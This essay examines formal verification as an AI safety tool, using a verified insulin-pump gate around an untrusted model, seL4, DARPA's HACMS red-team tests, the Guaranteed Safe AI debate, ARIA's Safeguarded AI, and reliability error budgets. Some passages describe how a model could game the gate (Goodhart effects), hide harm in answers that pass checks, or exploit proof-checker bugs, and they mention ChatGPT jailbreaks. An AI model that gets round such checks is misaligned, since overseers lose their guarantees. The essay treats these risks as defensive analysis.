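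A pump attached to a patient is not a finite machine with a complete description either. Any proof about the total insulin in the patient's body starts from assumptions about the patient. If those assumptions allow injections by hand, the limit on that total does not follow from them. The completeness theorem then guarantees that some model of the assumptions violates the limit, and looking for one can reveal a missing assumption. But the engineer cannot use the theorem to determine whether this patient will ever inject insulin by hand.

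Every safe gate has a proof in some true theory, because one could simply add its safety as an axiom. Li and colleagues describe a less trivial version that Turing found in 1939. His method starts with a theory, adds the statement that the theory is consistent, and keeps repeating this, continuing past infinitely many steps. With the right choices along the way, any true statement of the same form as the dose limit eventually becomes provable. But no algorithm can always recognize the right choices, so somebody still has to decide which theory to trust.

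Tegmark and Omohundro's practical advice holds even without the completeness argument. A developer can decide to deploy only systems that come with safety proofs. If nobody can explain why a system is safe, exposing it to a capable attacker is unwise, even if it happens to be safe.

### The cost in capability

Tegmark and Omohundro expect this policy to reduce performance only slightly. In their plan, neural networks learn how to do a task, and AI tools then turn what the networks have learned into ordinary code with a proof. They argue that neural networks are powerful because they are easy to train, and that their obscurity has no benefit after training. But they concede that an AI system might have to be an AGI before it could put all its own knowledge into code, and that by then it could be too late.

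Critics doubt that general-purpose AI will fit into any class that people can verify. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspects that a provably safe AGI could exist only as a fictitious design that needs an infeasible amount of computing power. He adds that a revision of physics could make the proof irrelevant. The paper makes the stronger claim that even a safe system could not be proved safe. None of the theorems here supports a claim that general, but Goertzel's doubt is harder to dismiss. People want a general-purpose assistant because it can do things its developers did not foresee, and each restriction that makes verification easier removes some of those abilities.

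How much capability an AI system loses to a restriction depends on the property being verified. Suppose a coding agent must never start a program that runs forever. Rice's theorem rules out a perfect test for such programs, but the agent can run every program with a ten-minute limit. It is then trivial to prove that each one stops, and the agent loses only the programs that need more time.

There is no similar trick for "never give harmful medical advice". That requirement has no exact definition, and Rice's theorem applies only to properties that have one. The developer of a medical assistant therefore gets stuck writing the specification, before undecidability becomes relevant.

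## Is it enough to verify only part of an AI system?

A developer who cannot specify everything an AI system should do can still prove something about one part of it, which is called partial verification. In the insulin pump, only the gate is verified, not the language model. Whether that is enough depends on whether the system can cause the harms that matter only through the verified part.

### How a small proof covers a large system

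The gate may have only a few dozen lines of code, but the proof about it gives a guarantee for the whole pump:

1. Every minute, the AI model sends the gate a message. The message can be anything, including nonsense.
2. The developer has proved that, whatever the message, the gate either does nothing or orders a dose that keeps the four-hour total at or below L.
3. The motor delivers insulin only when the gate orders it.
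4. Every unit the pump delivers therefore belongs to a dose the gate ordered, so the total stays at or below L.

This argument holds for any message the model sends, so the developer doesn't need to know anything about the model's size, training or goals. The developer can therefore upgrade the model without a new proof, and the guarantee holds even if an attacker takes control of it. By contrast, test results for a model may stop applying as soon as somebody retrains it.

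Step 3 is an assumption about the pump's construction. Suppose the pump has a service port that lets technicians run the motor directly, and the model can send commands to that port. The theorem about the gate would still be true, but the pump could exceed L.

The assumption can also fail if the gate and the model share a processor. The model's software might overwrite the gate's list of past doses, so that the gate works from a wrong total. It might also use so much processor time that the gate never runs. In that case the dose limit holds, because the motor gets no commands, but the patient gets no insulin. The operating system's kernel is responsible for keeping programs apart, so it belongs to the gate's trusted base.

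### seL4 and the HACMS helicopter

The best-known verified kernel is seL4, which has roughly 8,700 lines of C code. In 2009 its developers completed a machine-checked proof, in Isabelle/HOL, that the code does only what a precise specification allows. Later proofs showed that, if permissions are set suitably, one program cannot alter another's data and cannot read it, except perhaps by observing timing.

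The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, some assembly code and the code that starts the kernel all work. For some processors, later work removed the assumption about the compiler by checking the compiled machine code against the C code. The system designer is still responsible for the permissions. If the designer lets the AI model write to the gate's memory, seL4 will allow it without violating its specification. Hardware is also a weakness, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the machines they run on. On some memory chips, for example, reading one row repeatedly and very rapidly can flip bits in the next.

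The US military research agency DARPA tested partial verification in a program called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). Researchers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter drone and of Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. They verified critical components, including the kernel, and left much of the rest unproved. DARPA also brought in a red team, a group of professional attackers who try to break into a system to show its owners its weaknesses.

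The red team had easily taken over the original quadcopter. They then spent six weeks trying to break into the rebuilt one, with full access to its source code, and failed. In the helicopter test, the attackers started with control of an unproved part of the onboard computer but could not reach the flight controls.

This is good evidence for partial verification because the attackers could also target anything the proofs assumed, such as the hardware and the permissions. But the tests were about keeping intruders out, and a helicopter that can't be hacked can still crash. Ammann adds in *Safeguarded AI*, a research plan from May 2026, that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size.

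### Harm the insulin gate does not prevent

Even if the gate, the kernel and the motor all work perfectly, the patient can come to harm in several ways.

The glucose sensor may be faulty. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers this patient's blood sugar by 40 mg/dL (milligrams per deciliter), and the model's target is 120. The real level is 140, but the sensor reads 240, so the model proposes 3 units. The gate allows the dose because 3 is below the limit of 10. The patient's blood sugar then falls to about 20, which can be fatal.

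A dose below the limit can be harmful even when the sensor works. The patient may get 6 units for a meal and then not eat it, or the manufacturer may have set the limit for a large adult when the patient is a small child.

Withholding insulin is also dangerous. The model may propose nothing all night, or the gate may block part of the dose for an unusually large meal. Without enough insulin, a person with type 1 diabetes can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening buildup of acids in the blood. A gate that only blocks doses cannot make the model propose one, so the developer would have to add a simple backup program that delivers a low, steady dose whenever the model proposes none.

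Finally, the model can affect the patient without using the pump. Sarkar's models explain their doses in plain words, and an explanation might include "Take 6 more units with your insulin pen." If the patient does so, that insulin bypasses the gate. The assumption in step 3 still holds, because the pump's motor did nothing. The developer could restrict the model to a short list of approved messages, but the patient would then lose most of the benefit of the explanations.

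A proof about blood sugar instead of units of insulin would cover some of these cases. But the developer would then need a mathematical description of the patient.

### Proposals to prove more

Tegmark and Omohundro want to control access to nearly everything dangerous that an AI system might use. In their plan, devices such as drones, graphics processors and DNA synthesizers contain secure hardware that checks each action against a formal specification before the device carries it out. They call these checks "provable contracts". An AI system whose workings nobody understands could still use such a device if it supplied a proof that the action was safe.

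They describe a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus with drones. They propose a separate safety check at each stage, so that the design software would not produce the virus, the synthesizer would not make the DNA, and the drones would not fly. The group would have to get past all three checks. But "safe for humans" is a much harder specification than "at most 10 units in four hours".

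*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a more general framework with three components: an environment model (which it calls a world model), a specification and a verifier. The verifier has to give a quantitative guarantee that the AI system meets the specification according to the environment model. This can be a proof that failure is impossible or an upper limit on its probability. The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

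| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment model | 0: none, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: handwritten rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
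| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a sound guarantee with a proof short enough for people to check |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the verifier tests the system and can calculate how much it has left untested. At level 9, it gives an upper limit on the probability of failure, and this limit is certain to be correct relative to the environment model.

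The insulin gate scores very well on two of these scales. Its proof takes a paragraph, which puts the verifier at level 10. With respect to the patient, the environment model is at level 5, because the pump's dose limit holds whatever the patient eats or does. The specification is only at level 3. If the developer raises it by adding a rule about blood sugar, the environment model drops to level 3 at best, since nobody can derive a patient's response to insulin from the laws of physics. Partial verification gives strong guarantees because developers choose properties they can prove with little knowledge of the world.

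### Can anyone model the patient?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the knowledge needed for the more ambitious proofs does not exist. Biology has no complete set of rules from which to derive what a drug or a virus will do. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations modeled 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to show all its effects.

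Even with a perfect set of rules, we would need data about the starting state. Dickson points out that a team at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Society is even harder to map. To prove that a chatbot's answer will not mislead anyone, we would have to know who will eventually read it and what they already believe.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is not very convincing, because an attacker needs only one working plan and can change it along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan the attacker might try.

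*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a point-by-point defense by someone who co-wrote the proposal, gives a better reply. A model used for a safety proof only has to give a range that is certain to include what will happen, not an exact prediction. Such a range is called a sound overapproximation. Starting data can likewise be incomplete, because a range of possible starting values is enough.

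The defense also describes the black-box simplex architecture, in which a simple backup controller can take over from the AI. Before each action, the verifier checks that the backup could still keep the system safe afterwards, so it does not have to show that the AI will always act safely.

In the simplest version for an insulin pump, the backup just stops all insulin. The gate allows a dose only if the patient's blood sugar would stay at or above 70 mg/dL with no further insulin. The following figures are invented, and assume that no earlier insulin is still active:

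1. The sensor reads 180, and the developer assumes that it is off by at most 30. The real level is therefore at least 150.
2. The developer assumes that one unit lowers blood sugar by somewhere between 20 and 60 mg/dL, depending on the patient and the time of day.
3. In the worst case, blood sugar can fall by only 80 before it reaches 70, and each unit uses up 60 of that. The gate can therefore allow about 1.3 units.
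4. Exercise also lowers blood sugar. If the developer allows for a further fall of up to 80 from exercise, the gate cannot allow any insulin at all.

The first three steps support the reply to Dickson. The gate has a guarantee about blood sugar that required no simulation of the patient's cells. The guarantee covers sensor errors of up to 30, but not the error of 100 in the earlier example. However, it makes treatment worse. For a patient whose blood sugar falls by only 20 per unit, 1.3 units will lower a level of 180 to about 154, which is still too high.

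Dickson's objection still applies at step 4. A developer can always make the ranges wide enough to be safe, but the gate may then block nearly every useful dose. Narrower ranges need evidence from clinical studies, and a patient who falls outside them loses the protection. The defense includes a proposal to monitor the system as it runs and switch to the backup when observations leave the predicted range. This works well for a robot that can stop moving, but less well for a pump, because stopping the pump does not remove insulin already in the body.

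The two sides disagree similarly about DNA synthesis. The defense proposes to check every protein that a virus can make against every protein on the surface of human cells. If none of the virus's proteins could help it enter a cell, the virus cannot infect a person. This check would avoid simulating a whole body, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies, and the defense concedes that it is beyond current capabilities. It would also miss some dangers, since a gene for a toxin can be harmful even if no virus enters a human cell. A synthesizer that refuses to make pathogens on a fixed list is much more practical, but it would not block new ones.

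Dickson also asks how a user can tell that the machine in front of them is the one the proof covers. The defense suggests using tamper-resistant hardware and cryptography that ties a proof to a particular system. A digital signature can show that a pump runs the verified gate, but someone still has to measure whether the motor delivers 3 units when the gate orders 3.

### Feasibility and competition

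Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing tool Hypothesis, raises different objections in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. One is that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large to verify usefully. This is a strong objection to proofs about the model itself, since the networks in the verification contests are much smaller. It does not affect the insulin gate, because the gate's proof makes no claim about the model's parameters.

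Hatfield-Dodds also argues that an environment model just moves the problem, because the developer has to convince people that the model is accurate. He would prefer developers to spend their time on threat modeling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or would not happen. He is right that the problem moves, but moving it can help, because a doctor can check and dispute a claim like "One unit lowers blood sugar by at most 60", which is easier than judging billions of parameters. Threat modeling is also how a developer would find out that the gate needs a rule about blood sugar.

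Hatfield-Dodds doubts that handwritten or automatically generated software will outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If it doesn't, replacing neural networks with verified code, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, would sacrifice a lot of capability. A gate would sacrifice much less, because the neural network stays in place and the system loses only the actions that the gate blocks.

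Another proposal is to build AI systems that only help people write verified software and never act on their own. Hatfield-Dodds considers this unstable, since anyone could repeatedly ask such a system for the best next action and have a robot carry out the answers. A gate is similarly limited because it protects only the devices that contain it, and nobody can make every developer install one.

Omohundro answers doubts about feasibility by arguing that engineers can design systems so that their safety is provable, rather than having to verify whatever AI companies happen to build. He also thinks that testing will be inadequate against powerful adversaries, because they look for the cases that the testers missed. In an example from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, OpenAI had ChatGPT tested for months before its release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

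The argument about adversaries shows that testing is not enough, but not that a proof is possible. Engineers can redesign a pump, a kernel or a network connection until they can prove it safe, but they cannot redesign the patient. The defense of the proposal similarly recommends the approach for power grids, supply chains and other areas with a solid scientific basis, but describes it as unpromising for chatbots.

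### Harm through permitted actions

A series of actions can cause harm even if a gate correctly allows each one. Suppose an AI agent is allowed to send ordinary requests to other computers, and an old database server has an undiscovered bug that a particular sequence of those requests triggers. Nobody can write a rule against that sequence, because nobody knows about the bug. To rule out all such harm, the specification would have to describe all the computers the agent can reach, including their faults.

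Something similar can happen with the insulin gate. The model could propose 10 units at midnight and another 10 every four hours and five minutes after that. The patient would receive 60 units in a day, although no four-hour period would contain more than 10.

However, a specification does not have to list every dangerous combination if it can describe the outcome to avoid. The dose limit, for example, already rules out every sequence of small doses that adds up to more than 10 units in four hours, including sequences that nobody has thought of. The developer can prevent the 60-unit day by adding a daily limit.

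This works only for outcomes that the gate can calculate from its own records and its environment model. The gate records units of insulin, so it can enforce any limit on units. The agent's gate has no record of what happens inside someone else's database server. Its developer could allow requests only to a few known servers, which would be safer but make the agent much less useful.

A capable AI system makes the problem worse. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* warns about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people or machines optimize for it. A four-hour total may measure danger well as long as the model proposes ordinary doses. But if developers train the model to reach some other goal and penalize it only when the gate blocks a dose, they reward it for finding harmful doses that the gate allows.

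*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* considers the related worry that an AI system could hide something harmful in an answer that passes every check. It proposes requiring a proof that only one answer meets the specification. The AI system can then only give that answer or decline, which leaves it almost no room to hide anything. This might suit some mathematical problems, but most tasks have many acceptable answers, so the paper suggests a weaker version that limits how much choice the AI system has. Declining can also be dangerous, for example when a patient needs insulin.

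### ARIA's Safeguarded AI program

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been testing these ideas since 2024. Its Safeguarded AI program originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings behind a verified "gatekeeper", and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI program changed course before the agency was reorganized. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains why David Dalrymple, then the program's director, dropped a plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team. Commercial models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for the team went to tools for modeling and proof.

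ARIA later canceled the next round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. According to the program's page, *Safeguarded AI*, events had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The program now focuses on making society more resilient.

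In August 2026 ARIA reorganized its research areas and moved the program from the area that *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) had set out to a new one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. ARIA says that the old area's full remit continues and that the change affected no active funding. The program has £59 million and should run until the end of 2027.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme now funds eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, also invites proposals for further security-critical components. Each component needs machine-checked proofs of its main security properties and a clear statement of its assumptions, and a red team will attack it. Applicants in the latest round are due to be notified on November 30, 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

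Cybersecurity is a sensible choice given Dickson's objections, because computers are far easier to model than a human body. The choice also builds on HACMS, whose former leader, Kathleen Fisher, now runs ARIA. But the program has given up, at least for now, on its most ambitious aim, making gatekeepers the normal way to deploy powerful AI.

AI may make the proofs themselves much easier to produce. Dickson expected it to help with proving but saw little sign that it would soon solve the problems of modeling and specification. Ammann is more optimistic about AI's help with modeling, but recognizes that as proving scales up, trust in the system depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. People will still have to check these carefully.

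### When a proof makes people overconfident

Dickson uses the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, to illustrate a sound but narrow proof. Engineers checked the lander's software for internal faults with a formal verification tool, but this gave no guarantee about the physical landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, removing every software fault would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

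That would be well worth doing, as Dickson agrees. But it becomes a problem if people hear "verified" and take less care with everything else. As an invented example, suppose that a million days of pump use without a gate lead to 100 serious injuries, 20 of them from exceeding the dose limit. A perfect gate would prevent those 20 and leave 80. If the hospital then stopped asking nurses to review the model's doses, and the other injuries rose from 80 to 110, patients would be worse off than without the gate.

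This mistake is easiest to make when the label describes the whole product but the theorem covers only one property. A user of the compression library lean-zip, for example, could easily assume that its proofs covered the archive parser, where one of the bugs was found. The risk also grows when the proof is the reason for giving the AI more freedom. A hospital might let a language model control a pump only because there is a gate.

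These are reasons to expect false confidence, but they don't show how often it happens. The tester who hid lean-zip's theorems from the AI agent expected the theorems to discourage it, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would have. Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs in unproved code next to the verified programs, but their count doesn't show whether the developers would have tested that code more thoroughly without the proofs.

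In a fairly simple direct experiment, researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same pump software, tell only one group that the gate is verified, and compare how many faults each group finds in the rest. Until someone measures the effect for a manufacturer's own product, the manufacturer can follow the example of HACMS and have a red team attack the whole device, including the sensor, the screen and the service port.

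## How much confidence can a guarantee state as a number?

A hospital choosing an insulin pump may ask how likely the pump is to deliver more than L units in four hours. The proof about the gate shows only that an overdose cannot happen if certain assumptions hold, so somebody still has to estimate how likely those assumptions are to fail.

### From a proof to a probability

Software does not wear out. A program without faults never fails, and a program with a fault fails whenever it meets the circumstances that trigger it. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, built a theory of certification on this fact:

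Chance of failure = chance that the program has a fault × chance that it fails if it has one

A proof gives people more confidence that a program has no faults, which lowers the first factor. It does not measure how often the program fails.

Suppose a developer is 99% confident that the insulin gate has no fault, and thinks a faulty gate would allow an overdose on one day in 10,000. The chance of an overdose on any given day is then 1% of one in 10,000, or one in a million.

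If 100,000 patients each wear the pump for four years, they use it for about 146 million days in total. A device that failed at random on one day in a million would cause about 146 overdoses. The gate has the same daily risk, but there is a 99% chance that it never causes an overdose and a 1% chance that it causes about 14,600. As Rushby and colleagues point out, the chance of never failing cannot fall below 99%, however long the pumps run. All the patients share the remaining 1% risk because their pumps run the same software.

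If 500 patients then wear the pump for 100 days without an overdose, the chance that the gate has a fault of the kind described falls from 1% to about 0.007%, because such a fault would probably have caused an overdose by then. A fault that appears once in ten million days would still go unnoticed, so Rushby and colleagues suggest calculating with whatever failure rate gives the most pessimistic prediction.

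They think aircraft certification already works this way, although nobody describes it in these terms. There might be a thousand test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights by the time they wrote. The tests can justify confidence in the first six months, when few planes are flying, but not in the whole life of the fleet. Safe operation during those six months then justifies confidence in the next six. A pump manufacturer could expand sales in similar steps, provided it monitored use closely enough to notice overdoses.

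### What testing can and cannot show

Regulators want failures that would bring down an airliner to be so rare that nobody expects one in the life of an aircraft type. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) explains how to turn this requirement into a number. A fleet of 100 planes, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10 million hours. If ten systems can each cause a crash in ten ways, each of those 100 failures must occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

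A system with that failure rate runs for an average of 114,000 years before it fails. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take more than a century on average. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli concluded from such calculations that testing alone cannot establish these rates. Fixing bugs found during testing does not help enough. In one program they examined, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

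Butler and Finelli allow an exception for software that works slowly in use but can run quickly in a test, as the insulin gate's software can. Three billion hours without a failure would support a failure rate below one in a billion per hour with 95% confidence. At 60 decisions an hour, that is 180 billion decisions, which a computer simulating a million a second would finish in about two days.

But this result would depend on the simulated proposals resembling those the gate will receive. If the manufacturer replaces the AI model, the new model may propose dose sequences that the test rarely included, whereas the proof covers every sequence. Neither the simulation nor the proof tests the real clock and motor, which run only in real time.

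Engineers have also tried to reach very low failure rates by combining several versions of a program from different teams. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, they fail together about once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can confirm the independence. If the two versions actually failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability a thousandfold. The assumption is also doubtful, because in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict.

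### A verified gate beside an unverified model

Multiplication works better when one of the two components may have no faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby developed this idea in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012), using the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The station's main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it is free of faults. A much simpler hard-wired system can also shut down the reactor. Littlewood and Rushby call a component like this simpler system "possibly perfect", where perfect means that it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. Perfection requires more than a correct proof, since the specification must also be right.

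Call the complex component A and the simple one B. The argument has four steps:

1. The system fails only if A fails and B also fails.
2. Assume the worst about B: if it has any fault, it fails whenever A does.
3. Whether B has a fault is settled before the system runs. Learning that it has one says nothing about whether A will fail on a particular occasion.
4. So the chance that the system fails on that occasion is at most the chance that A fails times the chance that B has a fault.

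If component A fails once in a thousand uses and component B has a one in a hundred chance of being faulty, the system fails at most once in 100,000 uses. Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary components would not be valid, because a case that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other.

The independence in step 3 holds only if both probabilities are known. In practice, an assessor has to estimate them, and the two estimates can be linked. If A fails during testing, the assessor may start to doubt the requirements that both components share. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a separate allowance for shared causes, such as one in 100,000, which doubles the total in the example to two in 100,000. Improving A or B cannot bring the total below this allowance.

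For the insulin pump, A is the AI model and B is the gate. Suppose the model proposes a dose above the limit once in a thousand days, and the gate has a 1% chance of being faulty. The formula gives at most one overdose in 100,000 days, plus an allowance for shared parts such as the clock.

However, step 3 fails if the manufacturer trains the model together with the gate in a way that rewards the model for getting harmful doses through. A fault in the gate then makes a failure of the model much more likely, so the developer can no longer multiply the two probabilities. The safe assumption is that any fault in the gate will eventually cause an overdose. The claim then depends only on the 1%, and the model's good record in earlier tests doesn't strengthen it.

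The formula also assumes that B checks for the right thing. In 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 was rolling violently in a series of stalls. A monitoring system treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as impossible, and therefore as faulty data. It triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor had followed its specification, so proving that its code met the specification would not have prevented this.

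### When the argument may be wrong

If every assumption holds, the chance that the gate exceeds its limit is zero. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should use such a figure directly. Let X be the disaster and let A now stand for the claim that the argument about it is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A risk report supplies only P(X | A), the chance of a disaster X if its argument A is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, the chance that the argument is flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The total chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example of a stated risk, in which a physicist spoke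 of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, a figure that no human argument is reliable enough to justify.

One in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1–1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite hospital studies suggesting that 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error, even though staff know a patient's life may depend on the arithmetic.

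If a flawed argument gives a risk estimate close to zero, almost any correction will raise it, whereas an estimate in the middle of the range could just as easily be too high as too low. A second, independent argument can reduce the chance that all the arguments are flawed, but cannot eliminate it.

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory, its model of the particular situation, and its calculations. Computer-checked proof is extremely good at preventing mistakes in the calculations, but it does much less to prevent them in the model, which in the pump's case includes the specification and the assumptions about the device.

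### An error budget for the insulin gate

In 2009, Rushby published estimates for errors of this kind. For a simple verified component, he thought an assessor could justify a chance of about one in 10,000 that the formal statements are wrong, a similar chance that the verification misses something, and a chance of one in 100,000 or less that the verification software accepted a bad proof. He gave no separate figure for the consistency of the underlying logic, and mentioned it only in a parenthesis, as a condition for certain specifications to be consistent.

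The figures below for the insulin gate are more cautious. They are illustrative, not measurements:

| What could be wrong | Chance |
|---|---|
| The specification | 1% |
| The trusted base, such as the compiler, clock or motor | 1% |
| The proof checker's verdict | 0.01% |
| The logic, because it is inconsistent | 0.0001% |
| Total, at most | 2.0101% |

The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not they are independent. These figures add up to 2.0101%, so the developer can claim at least 97.9899% confidence that the guarantee holds. Leaving out the last line, which covers the logic, would lower the total to 2.0100%. That is a change of about one part in 20,000, far less than the uncertainty in the first two lines.

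The chance that the logic is inconsistent would have to be about 0.22%, more than 2,000 times the figure in the table, to make up a tenth of the total, and 1% to match the specification. Someone who shares Edward Nelson's doubts about arithmetic might accept a figure that high, but it would still overstate the danger to the patient, because the theorem about the gate also has a short proof in a much weaker theory. If the skeptic thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the theorem is false if the logic is inconsistent, the last line becomes 0.001%.

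The history of mathematics gives some evidence that this second factor is low. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects many cases in which a published proof was wrong but the theorem was true. For example, an editor of David Hilbert's collected papers spent three years correcting mistakes, and only one paper turned out to be beyond repair. The essay describes its evidence as anecdotal, and the evidence concerns people who were trying to find true theorems. If developers reward an AI system for every accepted proof, it might use a contradiction in the logic to prove whatever they ask for, and the second factor could then be close to one.

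But such a system would first have to find the contradiction, and would probably find a bug in the checker much sooner. Given the number of soundness bugs that people and AI models found in Lean in 2026, 0.01% looks optimistic for a proof that an untrusted AI system wrote and only one checker accepted. If that figure rose to 2%, the total would roughly double. A second proof in HOL Light or Candle would bring it down again.

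The logic could also become important if developers greatly reduced every other risk. If the first three lines together came to 0.0001%, the logic would account for half the total. But assessors are unlikely to accept such a low figure for those three. Littlewood and Rushby report that British assessors commonly refuse to credit any system with a failure probability below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, however good the evidence looks. Even the lower limit is ten times the illustrative figure for the logic.

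The 2% is an upper limit on the chance that the guarantee fails to apply. It is not the chance that a particular patient gets an overdose, because a wrong specification or a faulty clock may never cause one. The developer can multiply the 2% by the chance that a failed guarantee leads to an overdose, but only with good evidence for the second figure.

### Larger systems

The budget covers a single small gate. Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, repeats computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1970 warning about programs made of many modules. If each module has a 99.9% chance of being correct, and errors are independent, a program with 1,000 modules has a 37% chance of being correct. With 5,000 modules, the chance is below 1%. Meyer concludes that AI-written code that is only probably correct cannot be good enough for large systems, and wants AI tools to produce specifications and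 proofs along with the code.

Proofs remove many of these errors, but the developer still has to specify every module. Suppose a system has 100 verified modules, each with a 1% chance of a wrong specification. If the mistakes are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one specification is wrong. The risk from the logic remains at 0.0001%, because all 100 proofs assume that the same logic is consistent. In a larger system, the logic makes up an even smaller share of the risk.

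Dijkstra's calculation is too pessimistic for a design like the pump's, where the dose limit does not depend on the AI model, but it is a good reason to minimize the number of modules that must be correct.

Shared assumptions also have a disadvantage. A contradiction in a logic used to verify 10,000 products would cast doubt on all 10,000 proofs at once. If some of the products had unrelated specification errors instead, engineers could recall those and leave the rest in use.

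### How far to trust the numbers

The 1% is a judgment, since nobody has measured how often a one-line specification for an insulin gate is wrong. Another engineer might say 0.1% or 5%. Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in half of the specifications they audited, but those specifications were for a variety of programs, and nobody had checked them so carefully before.

Specialists in software reliability have long been wary of such figures. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels that can be justified scientifically are "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes guidance that does not recommend methods for predicting reliability from how a program was developed, on the grounds that their results did not deserve confidence.

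Two methods can make the judgments less arbitrary. Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers to imagine 100 programs that had all passed a particular set of checks, and to say how many might ever fail because of an error that the checks should have caught. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes using the operating record of similar earlier systems. Both methods suit aircraft software, which has decades of history, but verified gates for AI models have almost no operating history.

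Several of the judgments can also be wrong for the same reason. The sum in the table is valid even if the four problems are not independent, as long as each figure is high enough. But a manufacturer in a hurry may write a careless specification, skip the tests of the motor and use an outdated checker, which would make the figures for all three too low.

Past records are least useful when the system or its surroundings change. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, argue that traditional safety engineering depends on a well-defined operating environment and predictable, testable behavior, and that AI systems in open environments often have neither. Fifty thousand days without an overdose under one model show little about a new model that has learned to look for faults in the gate.

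These objections weaken the total much more than the comparison. The 2% could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but the ratio between the specification and the logic would have to be wrong by a factor of 10,000 for the logic to matter more.

### Keeping a list of doubts

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose a way to handle doubts that does not depend mainly on numbers. Their method starts with an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The main claim rests on smaller claims, which rest on evidence such as proofs and test results. Wherever possible, the smaller claims should logically imply the larger one, so that any gap is visible.

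The developer then looks for "defeaters", which are reasons why the argument might fail. A defeater can show that a claim is false or merely that the evidence for it is too weak. For the insulin gate, one defeater might be that the pump uses local time. If a patient flies east and sets the clock forward three hours, a dose from one hour ago appears to be four hours old and leaves the window too early. The developer can fix this by making the gate count minutes since it started.

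Some doubts will remain. Bloomfield and Rushby accept a case if the developer has searched thoroughly for doubts, knows which ones remain, and has made a deliberate decision about each. For example, the developer might accept that the pump's timer could run slow by a few seconds a day. A doubt that nobody has noticed, or that somebody noticed and ignored, makes the case unacceptable.

They also describe how to calculate overall confidence. If the smaller claims are independent and together imply the main claim, the developer can multiply the confidence in each. Otherwise, adding the doubts gives a cautious limit, as in the error budget. But they generally prefer ratings such as low, medium and high. They cite a review in which Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and found that each could produce implausible results on variations of its inventors'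 own examples.

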